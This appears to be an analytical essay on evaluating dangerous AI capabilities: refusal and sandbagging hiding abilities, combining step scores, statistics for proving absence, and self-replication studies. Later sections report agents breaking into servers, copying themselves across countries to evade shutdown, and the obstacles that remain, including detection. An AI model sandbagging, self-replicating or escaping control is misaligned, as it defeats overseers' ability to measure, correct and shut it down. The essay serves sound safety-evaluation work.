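An obstacle that stops a system from doing something may hide an ability or show that the system lacks it. Which is true depends on whether the obstacle is in the model, the test, the user or the outside world, and on whether we are asking what the model can do or what a person using it can do.

Refusal is an obstacle within the model. Developers often produce it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually leaves the underlying abilities intact, because it changes the model relatively little and is easy to undo or get round. The model attempts harmful tasks less often, but would succeed at the same rate as before if it tried. Refusal therefore hides the model's ability. A person who gives up at the first refusal lacks the specific ability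 to get the instructions from that model, unlike someone who finds a prompt that works.

Sandbagging is harder for their test to handle. Suppose a model works out every sum correctly and then adds one to lower its score. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording of the question, so they count as attempts at addition, and the evaluator records that the model tried to add and failed. The full definition could still lead to the right verdict if the evaluator thought of the explanation "adds, then adds one", which explains the answers better than "tries to add".

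A short time limit or a missing tool in the test is a background condition, like bad light for Kevin, so it can hide an ability. But if the evaluator supplies the tool and the model then succeeds, Willie's case applies. When a calculator does the multiplying, the ability to multiply belongs to the calculator, or to the model and calculator together. For most questions about harm, the ability should be attributed to the model and tool together, because a user could have both.

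*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that process images as well as text, describes a way to find which step a model can't do. The evaluator measures success on a step with no help, with correct answers to the steps it depends on, and with false answers to those steps. If a model fails without help but succeeds with the correct answers, its difficulty lies in an earlier step. That difficulty may not protect anyone, because a user who can do the earlier steps can supply the answers.

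A user's lack of skill doesn't make the model less competent, just as a laboratory protocol is no worse when a clumsy person reads it. But if the question is whether a novice with the model could make a virus, the novice's skill is one of the enabling conditions. Without it, the user and model together lack the ability, so nothing is stopping them from using it. A user with a model's help can also be able to do things the model can't do alone. Harding and Sharadin leave users' abilities to another paper, but they note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it by itself.

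A novice may also acquire the skill while attempting the task. Suppose she can't culture cells today, but if she tried, the model would coach her until she could. She is like the dead wire that becomes live when touched. On the simple analysis, she already has the ability because she would succeed if she tried, but on Lewis's she doesn't have it yet. The simple analysis is more useful here for assessing risk, since a test of her present skill would miss the danger.

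Obstacles in the outside world usually don't remove general abilities. In Harding and Sharadin's view, a perfect filter on a model's answers would be a mask, leaving the model with its general ability but without the specific ability to produce harmful answers in that product. A trained chemist who can't buy a controlled reagent is in Ben's position. She knows how to do the synthesis but can't do it today. The claim that she could produce the substance now, with what she has, is false, but it would become true if she found another supplier.

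Some outside obstacles work like finks, in that they remove access only when someone tries to misuse it. Suppose a company closes a customer's account at the first suspicious request. Until then the customer has full access to the model, so an inspector who checked beforehand would find nothing missing. Closing the account ends the customer's access but does not change the model's own abilities.

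### Remaining disagreements

Harding and Sharadin consider a model whose training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could ever make it try to produce any. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and their own analysis would then imply that it has the ability, even though it seems natural to say that the training removed it.

This is a version of Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer's old objection to conditional analyses. In Kittle's example, adapted from Lehrer, Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets. If he tried to take one from a bowl, he would get it, but he can't bring himself to try, so he seems unable to take one. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt an amendment by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. Under this amendment, an agent has an ability only if some action is practically available to the agent and trying that action would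 typically bring about the result. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

Kittle argues that the amendment does not escape the objection. He is criticizing the original account, which is about what people can do, and some of his other criticisms don't apply well to models. For example, he objects that things without minds can't try, but Harding and Sharadin define trying in a way that doesn't require a mind. Measuring availability by probability creates a separate problem. The usual method of turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every fragment of text a nonzero probability, so the difference between a model that can't produce hate speech and one that hardly ever does becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how small a probability counts as inability.

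The accounts also disagree about a model that gives dangerous instructions in response to only one strange prompt. Harding and Sharadin's analysis implies that the model has the ability if it responds this way reliably to that prompt and its answers count as attempts. Jaster's view requires success across a sufficient proportion of situations, and one prompt among millions may not be enough. An attacker who can search for prompts and share them needs only one that works. The proportion of prompts that work is more informative about harm that ordinary users might encounter by accident.

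Researchers who work on improving models sometimes define capability more simply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This definition suits the paper's purpose, which is choosing training data, and the paper warns against treating a single failed item as a lack of capability. But if a model consistently refused a whole group of questions, the refusals would count as a weakness under this definition, even if the model knew the answers. Voudouris (2026) argues that capabilities are dispositions and that benchmark averages fail to measure them. To measure a disposition, an evaluator has to work out which conditions affect the behaviour and then vary them.

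Harding and Sharadin's definition makes it harder to show that a model lacks an ability than the simpler definition does. On their account, a model lacks an ability only if there are no background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, and evaluators can test only some of those conditions. Harding and Sharadin also caution that the evidence is weak when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. This applies when a model with good refusal training is given dangerous requests, because most of its outputs are refusals, which the evaluator has to discard. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal states as well as its answers in such cases.

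## How do scores on separate steps combine into a claim about the whole?

Most serious harms take many steps, and evaluators usually test the steps separately. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators break a capability into parts, design and run tasks that measure the parts, and turn each result into a probability that the model can solve the task. Someone then has to combine these probabilities into a claim about the whole harm.

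### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a harm requires ten steps, and an AI agent (a model that acts through software) succeeds at each step in 90% of runs. If the steps are independent, meaning success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, we can multiply the scores. The chance of completing all ten is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

If we don't assume the steps are independent, the same scores are consistent with any overall success rate from 0% to 90%. Suppose an agent attempts all ten steps in each of 100 runs, and fails each step in ten runs. If all the failures fall in the same ten runs, the other 90 runs succeed. If no run has more than one failure, the failures are spread across all 100 runs and none succeeds. In general, the probability of succeeding at the whole task can't be higher than that of its least likely necessary step, or lower than one minus the sum of the steps'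 failure rates (or zero, if that is negative).

If the agent gets three independent tries at each step, it fails a step only when all three fail, which happens once in a thousand times. Its chance of completing all ten steps then rises to about 99%. This figure hardly depends on whether the steps are independent of each other, because the limits are now 99.0% and 99.9%. It does depend on the three tries being independent, and on the agent noticing each failure and being free to try again. An agent that fails because it doesn't know a password will fail the second time too. A failed login may also alert a defender, who then locks the account. If a failure at any step forces the agent to start over, three attempts at the whole task give only a 72% chance of success.

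### Why errors cluster

In long tasks, errors are rarely independent, partly because some targets are easier than others. Suppose an agent succeeds at every step against half of its targets, and at 80% of steps against the other half. Its average score per step is still 90%, but it now completes all ten steps 55% of the time, mostly against the easy targets. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own probability of success for a given agent and grader. A benchmark average then describes a particular mix of tasks, and the same agent may score differently on another.

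Errors can also lead to more errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents doing software engineering got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step, but 40.4% after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If the software figures held throughout a long run and depended only on the previous step, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, the chance of ten correct steps in a row would be 61%. It is instead about 72%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer stretches of work.

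These figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next, since difficult tasks produce more mistakes of every kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about similar data. It also calculates that an agent with 99% success per step has a less than 50% chance of completing 69 independent steps, but treats this only as a baseline. Agents sometimes recover from errors, which raises their chance of finishing, and dependence between steps can move the overall success rate well above or below the product of the per-step rates.

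In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord modeled agents as failing at a constant rate during long tasks, like radioactive decay. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. He later revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, arguing that the rate of failure falls during a task. Compared with the constant-rate model's predictions, agents therefore do better on tasks longer than those they complete half the time, and worse on shorter ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, since runs on hard tasks tend to fail early and the remaining runs are mostly on easy ones.

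*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software workflows of up to 20 subtasks, and also on the subtasks separately. On the 20-subtask workflows, the models' pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtask pass rates. Some of this gap may come from the design of the test. Few subtasks depend on earlier ones, and the grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that matter for it, so an agent can pass without succeeding at 20 separate subtasks.

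*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, dependence between errors isn't reassuring, because runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

Multiplying the scores can be correct even if the steps aren't independent, provided each score is the chance of success given that the agent has just completed all the earlier steps. Evaluators try to measure this by starting the agent from a state where the earlier steps are already done. But an agent that did those steps itself might have left files in the wrong place or triggered an alarm, which would make its chance at the next step lower than the test suggests. It might also have learned something useful, which would make its chance higher.

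### What the list of steps leaves out

All of this assumes that the list of steps is complete. If the harm also requires an eleventh step that nobody listed, the scores overstate the chance of completing the whole task. An agent with a 35% chance of completing all ten listed steps and an independent 20% chance of completing the missing one has a 7% chance overall. If it can't do the missing step at all, its overall chance is zero, however high its other scores are.

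People also disagree about how much protection a missing step provides. *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning to measure tiny volumes of liquid with a pipette often takes months of training from experienced scientists, which terrorists can't easily arrange. A commenter who learned to use a pipette in high school replied that this seems a very weak defence.

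A second route to the same harm raises the agent's overall chance of success. If an agent has a 35% chance of succeeding by one route and an independent 35% chance by another, it has a 58% chance of succeeding by at least one. An evaluator who knows about only one route will report 35%.

Parts can also have a joint effect that none of them has alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models this with rules of the form "these capabilities together give that one". A set of capabilities is safe if repeatedly applying the rules never yields a forbidden capability. Spera proves that two safe sets can be unsafe when combined. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*, which is forbidden. A system with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ is safe, but the two together reach *f*. For instance, if one program can read a company's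 confidential files but can't send anything out, and another can send messages but can't read the files, the two together can leak the files.

The theorem shows that testing components one at a time can't guarantee that the combined system is safe, but not that any particular combination is dangerous or that dangerous combinations are common. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new, since computer security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions. Spera's contribution is to formalize the phenomenon for AI systems and provide methods for checking combinations.

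Spera also claims, too strongly, that no amount of care in designing the components can fix the problem. The same paper proves that a combination is unsafe only if it contains every member of some minimal unsafe set. If the designers know these sets and make sure that at least one member of each is missing from all the components, no combination of the components is unsafe. In the example, it is enough that no program can send messages. The practical difficulty is knowing the rules, which the theorem takes as given.

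In Spera's model, rules always work once their conditions are present, so the model has no impediments. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are present, *f* follows, whereas in Dharmakīrti's argument only the fitness to produce *f* would follow. Spera leaves open the case in which rules work only some of the time.

Spera examined 900 records of software agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of the records, some step had a joint requirement, meaning that it needed two or more earlier results together. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that joint requirements are common in this kind of work, not that 42.6% of systems have a hidden danger. An automatic rule identified the requirements in one of the benchmarks, and Spera has not finished repeating the analysis on other data.

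An evaluator who overlooks a necessary condition can wrongly conclude that a harm is possible, while one who overlooks a route to the harm or a joint effect can wrongly rule it out.

### What a run of failures can establish

A model that fails all 100 trials of a dangerous step may still have a true success rate above zero. If the rate were 3%, the chance of 100 independent failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so evaluators can exclude rates of 3% and above at the 95% confidence level. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact upper bound as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of trials and α is the risk of error the evaluator accepts. With 100 trials and a 5% risk, the bound is 2.95%. At that risk, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

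A 3% bound on the success rate per try still allows a high chance of success over many tries. Someone with a 2.95% chance per try has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 independent tries. The probability that the rate is below 3% also depends on how plausible the evaluator thought a higher rate was before the test, so the bound alone doesn't show that this probability is 95%.

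Evaluators need 299 trials without a success to show the rate is below 1%. Kaur (2026) reaches the same number in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If one trial succeeds, they need 473 trials. To show a rate below one in a thousand, they need almost 3,000 trials without a success.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean record, meaning one with no harmful output, should change someone's belief about the rate of harm. For a test of a given size, a clean record is weaker evidence of a lower rate when the harm is already rare. With 520 prompts, a clean record is about 14 times as likely if harmful output occurs 0.5% of the time as it is if the rate is 1%. It is only about 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

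Kaur reaches the surprising conclusion that for common harms, a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but at a rate of 1% we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate. This comparison is about how often a model produces harmful output. If the question is whether the model can produce it at all, Kaur agrees that one reproducible example is far more informative than a clean record.

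### Testing for absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) put the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacks a capability. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold, runs independent trials, and concludes that the success rate is below the threshold only if the results would be sufficiently unlikely otherwise. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this approach to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absence had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

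They also propose a sequential test, which lets the evaluator check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough. The method, due to Abraham Wald, keeps a running score that compares two possible success rates. Suppose these are an unacceptable rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.1%, and the evaluator allows a 5% risk of error in each direction. Each failed trial moves the score slightly towards the lower rate, and each success cancels out about 254 failures. If the model never succeeds, the test ends after 326 trials.

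That is more than the 299 trials above, but a test that clears a model only after 299 straight failures would not clear a model with the acceptable rate about a quarter of the time. To get that risk below 5% with a fixed number of trials, the evaluator would need 628 trials and would have to allow up to two successes. The sequential test usually stops much sooner. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

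Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent, because each test carries its own risk of that error. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two standard corrections, named after Bonferroni and Simes. With ten capabilities, the Bonferroni correction cuts the permitted risk for each test from 5% to 0.5%. To show that the success rate for a capability is below 1%, an evaluator would then need 528 trials without a success instead of 299.

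By contrast, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that Bonferroni's correction can hide real risks. The advice differs because that paper discusses studies that look for evidence of a model helping people cause harm, where a stricter standard makes danger harder to detect. In a test for absence, a stricter standard makes it harder to declare safety. The paper also says that a finding of "no significant difference" does not establish safety. It recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then must show that the real effect is smaller.

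The calculations in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* assume independent trials. Running one prompt 100 times may reveal little more than running it once. If an evaluator runs ten tasks ten times each, and the model always gets the same result on the same task, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 3%. Wan and colleagues had this problem with 55 runs per model in 11 simulated software environments. They calculated that treating the runs as independent would have made their margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

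The trials also have to resemble real-world attempts, and for tasks with several steps this includes what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones, at each of which an agent has failed ten times from a prepared state. Every try at a milestone counts as an attempt. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the evaluator can claim with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 real-world attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the evaluator can claim this for only 10 attempts.

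Both figures assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, and that its chance at a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test provides no way to check the second assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how it might fail when a hidden factor, such as a defender's outdated software, decides every attempt. If that factor is present 10% of the time, the agent has a 10% chance at either of two milestones in a fresh attempt. Its chance of passing both is also 10%, rather than the 1% that multiplication gives.

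### Can tests set an upper limit on capability?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better prompting, additional training or better tools. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory error) in a security benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

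The claim is consistent with the statistics of absence, because the upper bounds they provide apply only to a particular model, set-up and selection of tasks. The original 5% was an accurate measurement of GPT-4 Turbo with its first scaffolding, and more trials with that scaffolding would only have made it more precise. Barnett and Thiergart are asking about the best performance anyone could ever get from the model, which no number of trials with one set-up can establish.

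Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, draw a similar distinction mathematically. An evaluator can estimate a model's average performance on a stated distribution of tasks by sampling at random, without knowing anything about how the model works. A claim about every possible input is much harder to establish, because the model might behave differently only on inputs that nobody tried. For example, it might give dangerous instructions only when a prompt contains a certain password. For a large class of simple logical circuits, they prove that no feasible number of tests can reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one with a few errors. Their theorem applies to evaluators who see only answers, so knowledge of the model's structure could help.

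Such knowledge sometimes gives a firm upper bound. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that GPT-2, an early language model, can't process audio because of how its developers built and trained it. Tests can also support an upper bound when a model falls far short of what a harm requires. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that claims of inability can be strong if the developer shows a large margin of safety. It also uses GPT-2 as an example, because better tools are unlikely to enable it to cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart's claim is therefore too sweeping for weak models. It is much more convincing for models that nearly succeed, and *Safety Cases* expects arguments from inability to work less well as AI systems improve.

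Scores on separate steps can also understate a model's chance of completing the whole task. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while attempting the task.

Barnett and Thiergart's claim about lower bounds needs a qualification too. If a model succeeds once in 100 trials, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only about 1 in 2,000. They acknowledge that it is unclear how well a capability in one context carries over to another.

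Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where evaluators need to find everything attackers could get a model to do, rather than everything it could do. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose much of it if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations don't meet this standard. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that human testers failed to bring out.

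For misuse, evaluators also don't always need to put an upper limit on every ability. The whole harm can't be more likely than its least likely necessary step. If there is good evidence that attackers would succeed at one such step less than 1% of the time, the chance of the whole harm is also less than 1% per attempt, even if the model is excellent at everything else. But this works only if every route to the harm includes that step, and evaluators can't establish that by running trials of the step, however many fail.

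## How do evaluators choose the conditions to test, and what do the results show?

Evaluators have to work out before testing whether every route to a harm includes a given step, because trials of the step can't show this. They do so by turning the threat model into detailed scenarios. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on current practice among the industry body's members, describes how developers write these scenarios with specialists, drawing on past cases and projections of what models will be able to do. Developers then identify the abilities that would matter most and devise tests for them.

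*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides catastrophic AI scenarios into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats capabilities as the hazard because they may or may not lead to harm, but acknowledges that this choice is partly subjective. Most of the impediments lie between the hazard and the event, and capability tests mostly omit that stage.

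An AI agent might copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control so that the developer can't shut it down. To do this, it would need its own weights, a computer to run them on, the skill to install and start the copy, and a way to keep it running. Evaluators can turn each of these into a proxy task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tested whether a model could get hold of a computer by giving it simplified versions of real tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

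### Three kinds of assessment

A developer can infer that a new model is safe to release without safeguards if it scores lower on every relevant benchmark than an older model the developer has already judged safe to release that way. Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. The same reasoning applies if the new model performs about as well as a model that safeguards have made safe, provided the new model gets similar safeguards. These assessments are quick because general tests of science, mathematics and programming are often enough.

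Any mistake in the judgement about the older model carries over to the inference. The inference also depends on general scores tracking the dangerous ability, which they may not do if the new model has a different kind of ability. The Forum gives the example of a new type of input or output that makes a model more helpful with laboratory work. Such a model may need thorough testing even if its general scores are unimpressive.

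A developer whose model is stronger than any already judged safe can look for a bottleneck, something that the harm requires and that experts think the relevant actors lack. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model would supply it. If it wouldn't, the actors still lack a requirement for the harm, so the developer concludes that the risk is low. This is Dharmakīrti's inference from an absent cause to an absent effect, and it requires only one well-chosen bottleneck.

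The developer learns much less if the model does supply the missing condition. An agent that can pass identity checks has cleared one obstacle to copying itself, but may still be unable to install the copy. Even if a model clears every bottleneck on the list, the experts may have missed others. The Forum therefore treats this result as a reason for precautionary safeguards or a more realistic test, not as proof of danger.

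Evaluators also have to decide how well a model must do before they count a bottleneck as removed. In biology, developers may use human expert performance as the threshold, so a novice counts as still blocked if they do much worse than an expert even with the model's help. The Forum points out that this assumes novices well below expert level don't pose a serious enough risk.

In a threat simulation assessment, testers act out a substantial part of the scenario from start to finish. They might put an agent in a test network and see whether it can find and exploit new flaws without help, or give volunteers a series of laboratory tasks with and without a model. Testers don't have to guess which condition is the bottleneck, because the attempt will fail if the model or the volunteers lack anything essential, even something no expert had thought of.

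That doesn't apply to conditions that the testers supply themselves. The Forum notes that the organisers of an uplift study set the goal and provide the laboratory and materials, which removes obstacles that real attackers would face. Success in the study can therefore overstate the danger. The danger can also be greater than a failure suggests, since the study may have had too few participants to detect an effect, or a slightly different scenario might have worked. Threat simulations are also very expensive, and the Forum suggests that it may be better for developers to run them periodically than for every new model.

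### When experts pick the wrong bottleneck

A bottleneck assessment gives false reassurance if the harm doesn't require the condition the experts chose. The Forum's example is the ability to think up new biological threats. A model that does this poorly could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker can also combine two models that each fail when tested alone, getting ideas from one and practical details from the other.

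An evaluator may correctly find that a model can't pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. That doesn't rule out self-replication, because renting is only one way for the model to get a computer to which it can copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) showed that an agent could break into a poorly protected server and use that instead.

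In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to state the assumptions behind their use of tests like these. Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if a system that fails it would also fail the dangerous task, and if the evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify both assumptions for misuse, if their evaluators understood the possible ways of causing the harm as well as the attackers did. They don't see how anyone could justify the first assumption for AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might find a way that no human would have thought of and that doesn't require the tested skill.

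### A profile instead of a single score

A single score hides the difference when a model is strong on one condition and weak on another. *FUSE*, from September 2026, instead gives each model a profile with separate entries for three stages of misuse. The imagined attacker has a general scientific education but no expertise or laboratory, and uses a commercial model over the internet.

The knowledge entry comes from multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, weighted by difficulty. For the defence entry, an automated attacker holds a long conversation with the model and tries increasingly forceful ways to make it comply. The harm entry records how often the model complies and how usable the dangerous content is when it does. The entries have different units, so adding them would be meaningless.

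The framework's developers applied it to chemical and biological risks, using twelve commercial models released over 41 months. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence. The models that were hardest to persuade gave answers that were no less usable once they complied. Knowledge rose over time in every model family, but changes in defence varied by family, and the usability of harmful answers barely changed. Software around the model, rather than the model itself, silently blocked some requests, at rates of up to 78.6%. A tester who counted every unanswered request as a refusal would therefore have overstated how often the model itself refused.

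An AI judge scored defence and harm. Three experts checked a sample and scored it lower than the judge did, by about 24 points out of 100 for defence and 18 for harm, so *FUSE* uses the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

Separate entries for knowledge, an enabling condition, and defence, an impediment, are useful because some threats bypass the defence. If a thief has the model's weights, the defence entry is irrelevant, but the entries for knowledge and the usability of answers still matter. The profile also doesn't cover physical work, so a bad result can't show that the imagined attacker could make a weapon.

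### Do the warning signs come first?

Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model, because a dangerous model might be stolen or escape its developer's control even before its release. They look for precursors, which are abilities they expect a model to gain before it gains the dangerous one. If a precursor appears, they are supposed to stop until they have precautions in place.

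This plan depends above all on precursors appearing well before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this could fail. The dangerous ability might not require the precursor, or one underlying improvement might produce both at once. The precursor might also come first, but with so little time or training compute separating the two that the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test. They accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can currently justify such an expectation rigorously, and that no method exists for predicting the size of the gap.

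They propose that regulators make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions are very likely to hold. Because they think several of these assumptions can't currently be justified, the proposal would in practice stop the development of any system that a regulator considered high-risk. Even people who reject that conclusion can use the list to decide what to look for in a developer's safety report.

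### Self-replication in separate steps

Self-replication is a good test of these ideas because researchers have measured both its components and simplified versions of the whole process. The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The evaluators score the tasks separately and never ask a model to complete the whole sequence. Air and colleagues report that in the original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups.

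The UK AI Security Institute later reported that, on 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models did best at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

The UK AI Security Institute still considered real-world success unlikely, because an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected, and the test tasks are easier than their real counterparts. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

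One of these reasons for doubt, weakness at the later stages, is a missing ability that a better model may have. Another, detection, is an impediment that depends on how well people defend and monitor their computers. An agent that improved at every RepliBench task would have overcome the weakness at the later stages but might be no better at avoiding detection.

Whether a model would try to replicate itself (its propensity) may depend heavily on the situation. The institute found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested attempted it when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure.

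### An early claim about the whole sequence

In December 2024, before RepliBench, Xudong Pan and colleagues published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Later work, including *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) and *SOCK* (2025), cites both this paper and a 2025 follow-up. *SOCK* credits the two papers with documenting attempts at self-replication, avoidance of shutdown and chains of copies.

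In the follow-up, the model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of runs. But as Air and colleagues point out, the agent had direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to rent a computer or break into one. This shows that a model can copy itself when it is given that access. Because the test removed those obstacles, the result doesn't show that the model could spread against resistance, which is what most people would take a "red line" to mean.

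In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) counted the follow-up as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and the original RepliBench study as weak evidence that they can't. Under their scoring rules, this conflict makes the ability "speculative". They note that neither study showed a model replicating without human help across a realistic chain of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

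The two results conflict less than this label suggests, because a model might be able to copy itself to an open machine but not do some of the other things that replication in the wild would require. The review also selected its studies in August 2025, before researchers had tested the models that changed the findings most.

### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, removed fewer obstacles. They gave an agent a single prompt to break into a server, find the login details and install a working copy of a model there. The agent had to find the server's flaw itself, and a run counted as successful if the copy answered requests. The team excluded runs in which the model refused, which is the right choice for measuring competence because a model that refuses hasn't attempted the task.

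| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Claude and GPT run on their developers' machines and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights are public, rather than copies of themselves. The 81% therefore measures success at breaking in and setting up a model. To replicate itself, Claude would also have to steal its weights from Anthropic.

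That obstacle doesn't apply to models with public weights. Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 9 of 47 runs (19%), and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 48 (33%). Qwen3.5-122B refused in another 77 runs, and including those lowers its success rate to 7%. But its refusals offer little protection, because its weights are public.

Copying was again harder than taking control of a computer. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it attempted, and in 26% it also found the model files it was supposed to copy.

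The results also bear on Barnett and Thiergart's worry about precursors. Here the components did come first, since models were passing many RepliBench tasks when Claude Opus 4 could hardly ever complete Palisade's whole sequence. But Claude's success rate then rose from 16% to 81% between two models released three months apart, so a developer who planned to prepare safeguards only once the rate reached, say, 50% would have had no warning from the earlier model.

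Palisade also tested whether the copies could make more copies. In one experiment, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. Its copies then spread to Finland and India, exploiting a different type of flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the team ended the experiment.

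### Which obstacles remain?

These results change part of the UK AI Security Institute's assessment. Agents can now complete a sequence of steps that earlier models could complete only separately, if at all, and they can avoid identity checks by stealing a computer instead of renting one. Palisade's experiments did not test whether an agent could remain undetected, because nobody was trying to detect it.

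Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the agents also knew which machines to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough processors. In Palisade's public simulator, an agent produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of suitable targets, and the researchers call it an upper limit.

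Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He argued that companies would notice an agent sending 100 gigabytes through their networks every time it took over a new machine. This is a good objection to the idea that a large model could spread through well-run companies, but it has less force for small models and badly protected devices.

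Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) have since examined that case in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which considers models that could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would take up about 9 gigabytes, less than a tenth of O'Reilly's figure. The copies would spread slowly, doubling over days, but they would have no central point where someone could shut them off.

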